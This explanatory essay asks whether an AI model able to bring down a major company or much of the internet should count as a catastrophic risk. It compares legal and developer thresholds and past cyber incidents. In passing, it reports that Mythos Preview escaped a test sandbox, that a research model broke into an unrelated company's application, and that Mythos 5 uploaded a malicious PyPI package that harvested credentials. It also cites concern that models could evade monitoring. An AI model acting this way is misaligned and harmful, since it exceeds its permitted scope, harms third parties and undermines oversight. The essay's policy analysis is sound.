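# Should an AI model able to cripple a major company or the internet count as a catastrophic risk?

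## What was claimed, and what does the question ask?

Claude Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and computer code and can then write both. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, announced it on 7 April 2026 but declined to put it on general sale for computer security reasons. Anthropic wrote in the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before models of similar strength became common.

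AI developers try to decide in advance how dangerous a model must be to need special treatment. One tool is the capability threshold, a specified level of ability at which a developer or a law requires action, such as added safeguards or a halt. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and size of harm, whatever the model can do. Mythos raised the question of whether the ability to cripple a major company, or a large part of the internet, should mark a threshold for catastrophic risk. A column on the American news site Axios put the question most sharply.

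### The Axios column

On 8 April 2026, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote in Axios (2026) that officials believed Mythos was the first AI model capable of "bringing down a Fortune 100 company" or "crippling swaths of the internet", or of breaking into important defence systems. (The Fortune 100 are the hundred largest American companies by revenue.) They added that this was not hyperbole, citing conversations with "government and private-sector officials briefed on Mythos".

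The columnists named no government official. They quoted "a source briefed on Mythos", who complained that Washington neglects cyber security until a crisis comes, and "a source close to the Pentagon", who said that an enemy could reach Americans at home through a cyberattack. Neither source is quoted as saying that the model could bring down a company. The only named interviewee was Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, the group at Anthropic that stress-tests new models. He said that the industry must rethink how it releases future models. The line about a Fortune 100 company is therefore the columnists' own summary of what unnamed people believed. Their term "officials" also included people from the private sector, and in a news report of the same day Axios (2026) used "company official" for someone at Anthropic.

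Some of the belief probably came from Anthropic. Before the launch, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the company was privately warning senior government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. It also briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps to protect American civilian networks. The briefing did not let CISA test the model, which it still could not access on 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, does list government organisations among the outside testers. But where an official's belief rests on Anthropic's briefing, it adds little evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims.

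The column contained little evidence for its boldest line. VandeHei and Allen recounted how the model, during testing, broke out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and reached the wider internet, and how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an earlier Claude model against roughly 30 organisations. Both incidents are relevant to what such models can do, but neither brought down a company. The closest public support appeared a day earlier in a technical post by Anthropic researchers, which the columnists did not cite. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The maintainers of OpenBSD have since repaired it. Repeated crashes, the researchers wrote, could end up "potentially bringing down corporate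 networks or core internet services". The Axios wording is similar but omits "potentially".

No named official has publicly backed the claim about a Fortune 100 company, though some later spoke about defence systems. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency. In Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an anonymous official said more narrowly that the model had identified flaws within hours during a testing exercise, which did not mean that it had exploited them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, warned against taking the remark literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s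 what actually happened*. Former officials had earlier publicly voiced a more general fear. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), former defence secretary Leon Panetta spoke of adversaries using AI to burrow into sensitive systems and turn off the lights, but that was in February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos.

### Four claims in one sentence

Directly after the line about officials, VandeHei and Allen wrote that full release of the model "could unleash untold catastrophe", and went on: "So only carefully vetted companies and organizations" were getting access. A reader who nods along has by then accepted four claims:

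1. Mythos can find weaknesses in important software and turn them into working attacks.
2. Attacks of that kind would bring down a major company or much of the internet.
3. Damage on that scale is catastrophic.
4. The developer should therefore withhold the model from general release.

These claims need different kinds of support. Testers can examine what a model can do, but the damage also depends on who uses it, how well the victims are defended and how quickly they recover. Calling the damage catastrophic means measuring it against a stated threshold in deaths, injuries or money. Whether to withhold a model is a policy decision that requires weighing that choice against the alternatives.

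A person can consistently accept the claim about ability and reject the claim about release. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some security experts and developers of open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) wanted Anthropic to release Mythos so that every defender could use it. Their argument depends on the model being strong, because a model that finds flaws nobody else has found is most useful to the people who must repair them. The case for withholding the model also requires that attackers would gain more from general release than defenders would, which these experts and developers deny.

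The argument can also fail earlier, at the step from the model's abilities to actual damage. Isaac Evans, who founded the software security firm Semgrep, told Vicens in *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropics Mythos AI model overstated* that the model was "a real technical advance," but that what was known about how its abilities would carry over into practice did not justify the response.

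Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its skill at hacking. Yet it stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous models, had not required this, and that catastrophic risks "remain low". The risks it listed were chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) and the automation of research. Cyberattack was not on the list, so "low" cannot be assumed to cover hacking. Still, the case shows that a developer can restrict a model for its cyber abilities without first classing them as a catastrophic risk.

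The claim about damage is also vague in ways that matter for a threshold. "Bringing down" a company might mean taking its website offline for an afternoon or putting it out of business permanently. "Capable" could mean that the model does the work alone, or that it helps a novice or a skilled team with months to spare. And because the columnists joined their three outcomes with "or", their sentence is true even if the model can achieve only the easiest one.

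### From a flaw to an attack

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a mistake in code that lets someone do what the system should prevent. It is called a zero-day while nobody who could repair it knows about it, because defenders have had zero days to respond. One of the major operating systems is Linux, whose core, the kernel, runs most of the world's servers, where a company might keep its customer records.

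An intruder can't use a vulnerability without an exploit, which is a working method or program that takes advantage of it. How hard an exploit is to build depends on the defences around the flaw. If the company keeps its servers up to date and leaves the kernel's layered protections on, those servers are a hardened target. Such protections helped in Anthropic's tests. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel, many of which an outsider could trigger over a network. They also reported that after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them from outside.

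The model did better when the attacker already had an ordinary user's account on the machine. In a well-defended kernel, a single flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read or alter protected memory, which is of little use alone. The model combined two, three and sometimes four flaws, each making the next one usable, to give the attacker complete control. Such a combination is called an exploit chain, and Carlini and colleagues had nearly a dozen examples for Linux. At the imagined company, an intruder with a junior employee's login might therefore take over the whole server, but those tests suggest that a stranger using the same model would not have got in. On FreeBSD, another operating system, the model did build an attack that gave a stranger full control, partly because several of the usual protections happened not to cover the faulty code.

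Once the people who maintain the software learn of a flaw, they can write a patch to correct it, but many users install the patch late. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call this delay the "patch gap" and point out that the patch itself shows attackers where to look. WannaCry, a malicious program, spread around the world in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it used. If the company in the example postpones its updates for two months, its servers are no longer a hardened target, even though a patch exists. Operators of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger life or the economy, often wait far longer. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, that power plants and water systems often go years without updates because a change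 may stop parts from working together or set off a chain of failures.

Who controls the model also matters. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, and it can refuse a customer or cut one off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that make the model work), and the developer can then neither recall it nor enforce safeguards. Nolan described research by the security firm AISLE in which openly available models detected several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. That test was easier than searching a whole program, because the researchers already knew which pieces of code contained the flaws and supplied only those. But if an open-weight model came to match Mythos on whole programs, someone attacking the imagined company would no longer need access to Mythos.

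### One company, or what many companies share

Harm spreads differently from an attack on a company than from an attack on the internet, though the Axios sentence pairs the two as if they differed only in size. If attackers halt one manufacturer's computers, the losses fall on that firm and on the staff, customers and suppliers who depend on it, and competitors can take over some of its business. Shared infrastructure, such as the internet, is a service or component that many organisations rely on at the same time. When it fails, they all suffer, including those with excellent defences.

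A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, is the clearest case. Nearly everything in the public cloud runs inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share hardware, and a layer of software keeps customers' machines separate. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such layer. They judged that an attacker could easily use the flaw to crash the underlying computer, but the model failed to build an exploit that did more than that.

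Domain-name servers are less visible. They translate a website's name into the numerical address that computers use, so if they stop answering, nobody can find a site even if it is working. People worried about this layer before capable AI existed. *Someone Is Testing Methods for Taking Down the Entire Internet* (Morris, 2016) relayed a warning from the security expert Bruce Schneier that someone was probing the companies that run the internet's basic infrastructure.

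Damage can also spread through a common software component, because a flaw in it is a flaw in every product that contains it. Almost every major service that handles video relies on FFmpeg, a free library in which Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability. The vulnerability was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. A flaw in Windows was far worse. In 2017, attackers used a leaked exploit for it, widely attributed to the National Security Agency, in both WannaCry and NotPetya. Nolan counts those two attacks among the most damaging in recent history.

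Two accidents at Anthropic show the contrast on a small scale. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. In a separate test, Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In the hour or so it was there, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security firm that automatically installs new packages to check them for malicious code, and through it the model's code obtained credentials and reached further infrastructure. Fifteen systems are far from a crippled internet, but the single upload to a shared repository affected more systems than the search through thousands of separate targets.

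Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent are Fortune 100 companies that also run the largest clouds, so bringing down one of them could disable thousands of its customers, unlike bringing down a department store chain with the same revenue. Smaller organizations can also provide essential services. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, observed in Fortune (2026) that poorly funded state and local agencies run some water systems and power distribution, while the largest companies are better able to update their equipment. A threshold based on the fall of a Fortune 100 company would therefore cover harms of very unequal size and leave out a town's water supply.

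## Would the damage be large enough to call catastrophic?

Whether the damage would be catastrophic depends largely on whose definition one uses, because legislators and developers apply "catastrophic", or near equivalents such as "severe", to harms of very different sizes. Suppose an attack closed a large American company for several weeks and cost it $3 billion. That might be damage on a catastrophic scale under California law. The loss would have to be more than sixty times larger to meet the standard that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote for its own use in 2025.

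### The numbers in laws and company rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its strongest models and acting on the results. It covers risks of "severe harm", which a footnote defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work also covers lesser harms.

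California set a much lower threshold in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on large AI developers enacted in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is at least 200 times California's.

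New York's thresholds were slightly different from California's at first. The original RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a "critical harm" as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, the rewrite aligned the act with California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's numbers and, like California's law, counts only harm from a single incident.

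OpenAI now uses both scales. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, says the relevant risks include more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses from a single incident. Those are California's figures, but the statute also counts serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would be large enough for the statute but not for OpenAI's wording. The omission probably matters little, because OpenAI also states that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them. It adds that the *Preparedness Framework* may use a different definition.

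Anthropic's main policy gives no figure for how much damage counts as catastrophic. Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which was in force when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The closest it comes to a threshold is a passage on new biological weapons, which refers to damage far beyond that of COVID-19, a disease that killed millions. Anthropic kept the general definition in version 3.4, in July, but lowered the biological comparison to events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. The policy's table of dangerous abilities has no entry for cyberattack, which helps to explain the "low" rating in the Mythos system card.

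Anthropic treats cyberattack as a catastrophic risk in some of its documents but not in others. It handles the statutory definitions in separate documents, and it said on publishing its framework for complying with SB 53 that the framework covers cyber offence. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals to governments, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53 and listed offensive cyber operations among four risks whose potential harm is "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems".

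In addition to their size thresholds, the two state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a bank, the clause on cyberattacks would not apply, even if the bank lost $5 billion. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it is enough that the model gives a person expert-level assistance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, that classed a model as hazardous if someone could use it to cause at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and if the same damage would be significantly harder to cause without it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The test in SB 1047 addresses the concern in the Axios column better than the present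 law does, because the column was mostly about people who would use Mythos as a weapon.

### Four costly incidents

Some recent incidents give a sense of scale. None involved a frontier AI model, so neither statute would cover them, and the comparison is only about size.

NotPetya, a program that spread through the leaked Windows exploit, destroyed data while posing as ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for releasing it in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread from there to companies around the world. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million.

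Change Healthcare passes bills and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Criminals locked its systems with ransomware in February 2024, and its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, reported that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. The figure covers only UnitedHealth's own costs, not those of the hospitals and pharmacies that waited weeks for their money.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

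A cyberattack at the end of August 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such events, estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Suppliers and dealers bore much of that cost.

| Incident | Cause | Estimated loss | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (hundreds of billions) | SB 53, RAISE Act and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework ($1 billion), if lost business counts | The same three, if it does not | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (no number) |
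|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack | $10 billion | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Attack | $3.1 billion, parent company only | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | $5.4 billion, large US companies only | No | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Attack | $2.5 billion, UK only | No | Yes | Probably not | No |

The estimates are rough and cover different things, but no plausible correction would change the results in the *Preparedness Framework* column. NotPetya would have had to cost twenty times as much to reach $200 billion, and all four losses together come to about $21 billion, roughly a tenth of that. Deaths don't change the result either, since nobody has attributed anything like 50 deaths to any of the four incidents.

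### Is lost business "property"?

Much of the cost in the table is lost business, such as cars that Jaguar Land Rover did not build and flights that airlines cancelled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts these losses, because "economic damage" covers lost sales as well as damaged equipment. The statutes refer to "damage to, or loss of, property", and it is unclear whether lost revenue counts as property.

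The case for counting lost profits begins with both laws' definition of property as "tangible or intangible", which plausibly covers data and software, and perhaps a company's rights under its contracts. Both laws also exclude losses in the value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price. Legislators would hardly have needed that exclusion if "property" meant only buildings and equipment. They could have excluded lost profits in the same sentence, but they did not.

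The drafting history supports the opposite reading. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 used the phrase "damage to rights in money or property", and the original RAISE Act had almost the same phrase. Both legislatures replaced it. A developer's lawyer could argue that dropping "rights in money" narrowed the test to things a victim already owned, and in ordinary speech a profit that a company never made is not lost property. But the legislatures may only have been tidying the wording. During the pandemic, most American courts refused to treat closed restaurants' lost income as a loss of property under their insurance, but those policies usually required a "direct physical" loss, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't contain those words.

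On the narrow reading, two of the four incidents, Jaguar Land Rover and CrowdStrike, probably fall below $1 billion. Jaguar Land Rover recorded £196 million, about $260 million, as the direct cost of the attack in the quarter that ended in September 2025. CrowdStrike's update stopped computers without destroying much on them, and technicians could restore them by deleting one file. NotPetya would probably still qualify, because it wiped tens of thousands of machines. Merck, the drug company, claimed $1.4 billion for the attack under its property insurance, though that sum probably included some lost production. Change Healthcare is the hardest to classify. UnitedHealth attributed roughly $2.2 billion of its costs to responding to the attack and the rest to lost business, but the response included helping unpaid hospitals as well as repairing computers.

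The narrow reading has odd results. If a model acting alone stole $1.1 billion, the loss would be large enough, since stolen money is plainly lost property. If the same model stopped payments to half the hospitals in the country for a month, and technicians then restored every file, the damage might not qualify. The broad reading fits the purpose of the laws better, but a developer could rely on the narrow one to argue that its assessments need not cover attacks like the one on hospital payments.

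### Scenarios far larger than anything on record

Losses as large as those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* appear in models of hypothetical attacks. In October 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which attackers disrupt a major payments system. They estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion in output over five years, compared with a forecast without the attack. That figure is a weighted average of three versions of differing severity, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Spread evenly, the average is $700 billion a year, somewhat under 1% of world output.

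The same two institutions had modelled an attack on the electricity supply in *Business Blackout* (2015). In their scenario, malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power, some for weeks. They put the loss at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. They also expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed, and water supplies to be interrupted as electric pumps stopped.

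Both scenarios meet OpenAI's financial threshold, and the payments scenario is perhaps what Anthropic means by the destabilisation of global systems. But in each case the modellers assume that the attack succeeds and estimate the consequences. Their results show how much the world depends on payments and power, but they can't establish that anyone could carry out such an attack, with or without an AI model.

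Past cyber incidents have done much less damage. In a 2024 article for War on the Rocks, the cyber insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer counted 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, using a far lower threshold for catastrophe than OpenAI's. He put their combined cost at about $310 billion after inflation, an average of about $15 billion each. That total is little more than the cost of the mildest version of the blackout in the 2015 scenario. Johansmeyer attributes the low losses to digital damage being largely reversible. People must rebuild houses and roads after an earthquake, but after most cyberattacks they can restore systems from backups and resume work, often within days.

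Maersk's recovery from NotPetya supports this explanation. The company's staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and it kept shipping goods using manual processes while they worked. But the explanation does not cover physical equipment such as the generators in *Business Blackout*, for which spare parts can take months to arrive. Also, every incident in Johansmeyer's count dates from a time when a major attack needed skilled people, who were scarce. A model that made that skill widely available could make attacks more frequent or let attackers strike many targets at once, though it would not make computers harder to restore. The record is therefore good evidence about how victims recover from one attack, but weaker evidence about how many attacks to expect.

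### Can money alone make a catastrophe?

Some people would reserve the word "catastrophic" for mass death or irreversible losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* comes close to this view. Supporters of this view can point out that all the companies in the table recovered. UnitedHealth, one of the ten largest American companies by revenue, took in about $400 billion in the year of the Change Healthcare attack and still made a profit of some $14 billion. They can also argue that a low threshold would make the word less meaningful. If lost business counts, the table has two catastrophes within five months of 2024, and one of them, in July, was a mistake in a routine software update. Few people who lived through it would describe it with the same word as a pandemic.

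The point about recovery is sound for financial losses but less convincing for other losses in the same incidents. The attackers of Change Healthcare also stole data on about 190 million people, and criminals now permanently have many of those people's medical records. None of the definitions above quantifies that kind of loss.

The opposing view is that cyberattacks can kill, strike many organisations at once, and come one after another. Hospitals provide the best evidence on deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, compared patients who were in American hospitals when ransomware struck with earlier patients at the same hospitals. It estimated that from 2016 to 2021 the attacks killed between 42 and 67 people covered by Medicare, the public insurance mainly for those over 65. Including younger patients would raise the total. The estimate is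 close to California's figure of 50, but the deaths came from many attacks over several years, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act would count each attack separately.

An attack on a service that many hospitals share could concentrate the harm. In June 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, which analyses blood samples for several large London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. One confirmed death is far short of 50, let alone thousands, but such deaths are hard to trace and the real number may be higher.

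Power cuts could more easily kill over 50 people. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost electricity, and about two thirds of those deaths were from the cold. The storm would have killed some of these people even if the power had stayed on. Still, an attack that kept a large region without power in winter could plausibly meet the Californian definition through deaths alone. It would probably not meet OpenAI's, which requires thousands of people dead or gravely injured.

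The argument from repetition depends on a difference in wording. California and New York count only the harm from a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such limit, and one reason the company gives for monitoring hacking ability is that a model could increase the volume of existing attacks. Twenty attacks as costly as NotPetya would cost $200 billion in total, as would eighty as costly as the one on Jaguar Land Rover. Johansmeyer's total shows that losses of about that size have been bearable when spread over 25 years. Recovery would be harder if they all came within a year, because the same limited number of specialists would have to restore every victim's systems. Even then, the losses from separate attacks would not be added together under the two state laws.

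OpenAI also does not require the damage to be permanent. It tracks a danger closely only if the harm would be felt immediately or would be impossible to remedy. This seems better than requiring permanence, because a payments system that failed for a month would bankrupt many sound businesses even if it then recovered fully.

So economic damage alone can be catastrophic, even by a demanding standard. Of the two outcomes in the Axios sentence, an attack on a large part of the internet could do that much damage, but crippling one company usually would not. If an attack stopped all sales at a Fortune 100 company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the lost revenue would pass $1 billion in just over a week, but it would take four years to reach $200 billion. Even the company's permanent closure would fall short of OpenAI's figure in most cases, unless other businesses could not work without it.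 An attack on a large part of the internet would affect many more businesses. The CrowdStrike accident cost large American companies $5.4 billion when fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers crashed. If losses grew in proportion to the number of machines, a crude assumption, an outage about forty times as large would cost those companies alone more than $200 billion.

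## How do AI developers write the threshold?

Developers have to decide what to do with a model before anyone has misused it, but they can count deaths and financial losses only after an attack. They therefore define the harm they fear in terms of what a model can do, which they can test for in advance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements those policies share.

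### From a feared outcome to a rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from an outcome, such as a payments system failing on a scale that counts as severe harm. OpenAI then works out a threat model, which describes who might cause the outcome and how. For example, a criminal group might find an unknown flaw (a zero-day) in banking software, build an exploit for it, spread through the network and stay hidden until it is ready to strike. OpenAI next asks what stops such groups today. If the obstacle is that very few people can find zero-days in well-defended software, a model that finds them unaided would remove it, so OpenAI uses a description of that ability as the capability threshold. Finally, the framework attaches a response to the threshold, such as added safeguards or a halt.

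OpenAI published part of its threat model when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three catastrophic scenarios for cyber misuse: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance "with multibillion-dollar consequences". For each one, OpenAI assesses whether the model reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that an attacker needs. An intrusion that cost $5 billion would match the finance scenario but fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it, so the company seems to plan for smaller harms than its definition requires.

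### Would crippling a company pass OpenAI's five tests?

OpenAI writes thresholds only for dangers that pass five tests, which it wrote partly with Meta's framework in mind. The danger must be plausible, with a traceable causal path from a frontier model to severe harm. It must also be measurable and severe. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome without frontier AI, using only existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example). The harm must also be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI applies the tests to whole fields of ability, and cybersecurity has passed, but they can also be applied to the narrower outcome in the Axios column.

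A model that could help someone shut down a large retailer poses a plausible danger, since criminals have shut down big companies without AI. The harm would begin as soon as the tills stopped working. The danger is only partly measurable, because a tester can find out whether the model breaks into a simulated company network, but not how long a real company would stay closed. Shutting down a retailer would usually not be severe enough to qualify, though shutting down a payment network or a large cloud provider might be.

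The "net new" test is harder to apply because the result depends on how one describes the attack. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if it was previously out of reach "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If a novice shut down a retailer using a few hundred dollars of computing time, that would count as new, even though a skilled ransomware gang can already do the same. Almost any cyberattack can therefore pass the test if the imagined attacker is unskilled enough.

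By these tests, the ability to bring down one ordinary Fortune 100 company isn't enough to count as a catastrophic risk. But a model that can get into one well-defended company can probably get into others, so this ability would still be alarming evidence that the model may meet OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, which concerns many targets.

### High and Critical

OpenAI has two cyber levels. A model is rated High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Under the framework, it can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI warns that automation at this level could increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It also warns that a High model that could act alone for long periods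 might get around the company's monitoring and leave it unable to track any other risk.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity level for many "hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The danger OpenAI describes at this level is "catastrophe from unilateral actors", who might hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI regards novel operations as the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict.

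For a High model, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release, protection against theft, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use by its own staff. For a Critical model, it requires a halt to further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The halt ends when OpenAI has written that standard and met it. OpenAI released Astra with new safeguards two days after announcing that the model was Critical.

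OpenAI's explanation of the harm at the Critical level begins with "end-to-end exploits for all software", but the threshold itself requires exploits only in "many" systems. A model could therefore cross the threshold without having the ability that the explanation describes. This margin is sensible if the aim is to act early, but it means that a Critical rating doesn't show that the model could cause the catastrophe. Both levels also describe gaining access to systems, and neither mentions how much an attacker could then break, or for how long.

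### Why developers measure ability when they care about risk

A risk threshold would address the harm directly. It might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage, as Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They consider this more principled than a capability threshold but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on those thresholds when making decisions.

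A threshold written as a probability of harm is hard to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer will accept at most a 1% chance per year that its model leads to an attack costing $200 billion. It guesses that 50 groups would try, that one in ten would get past the safeguards, and that each of those five would then have a 0.2% chance of success. The total risk is 1%, just within the limit. If the true chance of success is 2%, the total is about 10%, or ten times the limit. The developer can't distinguish these cases with a laboratory test, because the chance of success depends on the attackers' patience and the victims' defences, and there are no past attacks of that size to estimate it from. A tester can at least observe whether the model produces a working exploit.

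OpenAI uses a model's capabilities to decide when to examine it more closely, and a judgement about risk to decide what to do. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is a risk standard with no numerical limit. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations, has "risk tiers" for cyber offence, but these tiers describe capabilities, and the top one repeats the wording of the Critical threshold almost exactly. OpenAI writes there that it considers the scale and probability of harm before accepting the remaining risk, but it doesn't specify what probability would be too high.

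A model's abilities are an imperfect measure of its risk, which also depends on who can use it. A model is much less dangerous if only fifty vetted companies can use it than if its weights are public and any user can strip out its refusals. The risk also falls as defenders fix the flaws the model can find, and it changes with what competitors do. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic also takes other developers into account in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it reasons that the total risk depends on several developers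 and that the one with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Six developers compared

Of the other large developers, Google DeepMind has a *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta has a *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft has a *Frontier Governance Framework* (the same title as OpenAI's legal document), and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a *Risk Management Framework*. Developers revise these texts often, so the table gives the date of each one. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

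| Developer and date of text | Cyber threshold | Who does the work | Target's defences | Ability or uplift | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates attacks, or the finding and use of flaws. Critical: builds zero-day exploits for many critical systems, or devises and executes novel attacks | The model | High: "reasonably hardened" for whole attacks. Critical: hardened | Ability | High: safeguards. Critical: halt until safeguards meet a Critical standard |
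| Anthropic, July 2026 | None in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*; a separate compliance framework has cyber tiers | – | – | – | Nothing under the policy itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A person with the model's help | Not specified | Uplift | Security controls, and a safety review before release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Compromises a whole corporate network, or exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can patch them | The model | Best practice, such as full patching | Uplift | No release if the uplift is significant; halt if the model uniquely enables the attack |
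| Microsoft, February 2025 | Significantly helps someone to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure | A person with the model's help | Not specified | Uplift | Review and safeguards; pause if they cannot reduce the risk enough |
| xAI, August 2025 | No level of ability; the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | A person with the model's help | Not specified | Neither: it measures refusals | No deployment above the limit |

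Meta's text comes closest to the claim about a Fortune 100 company. It describes a model that by itself compromises a well-defended corporate-scale network, such as one that is fully patched and uses two-factor authentication. OpenAI refers to "systems" and "targets", which could be single programs rather than a whole company. However, an attacker could compromise a company's network without bringing the company down.

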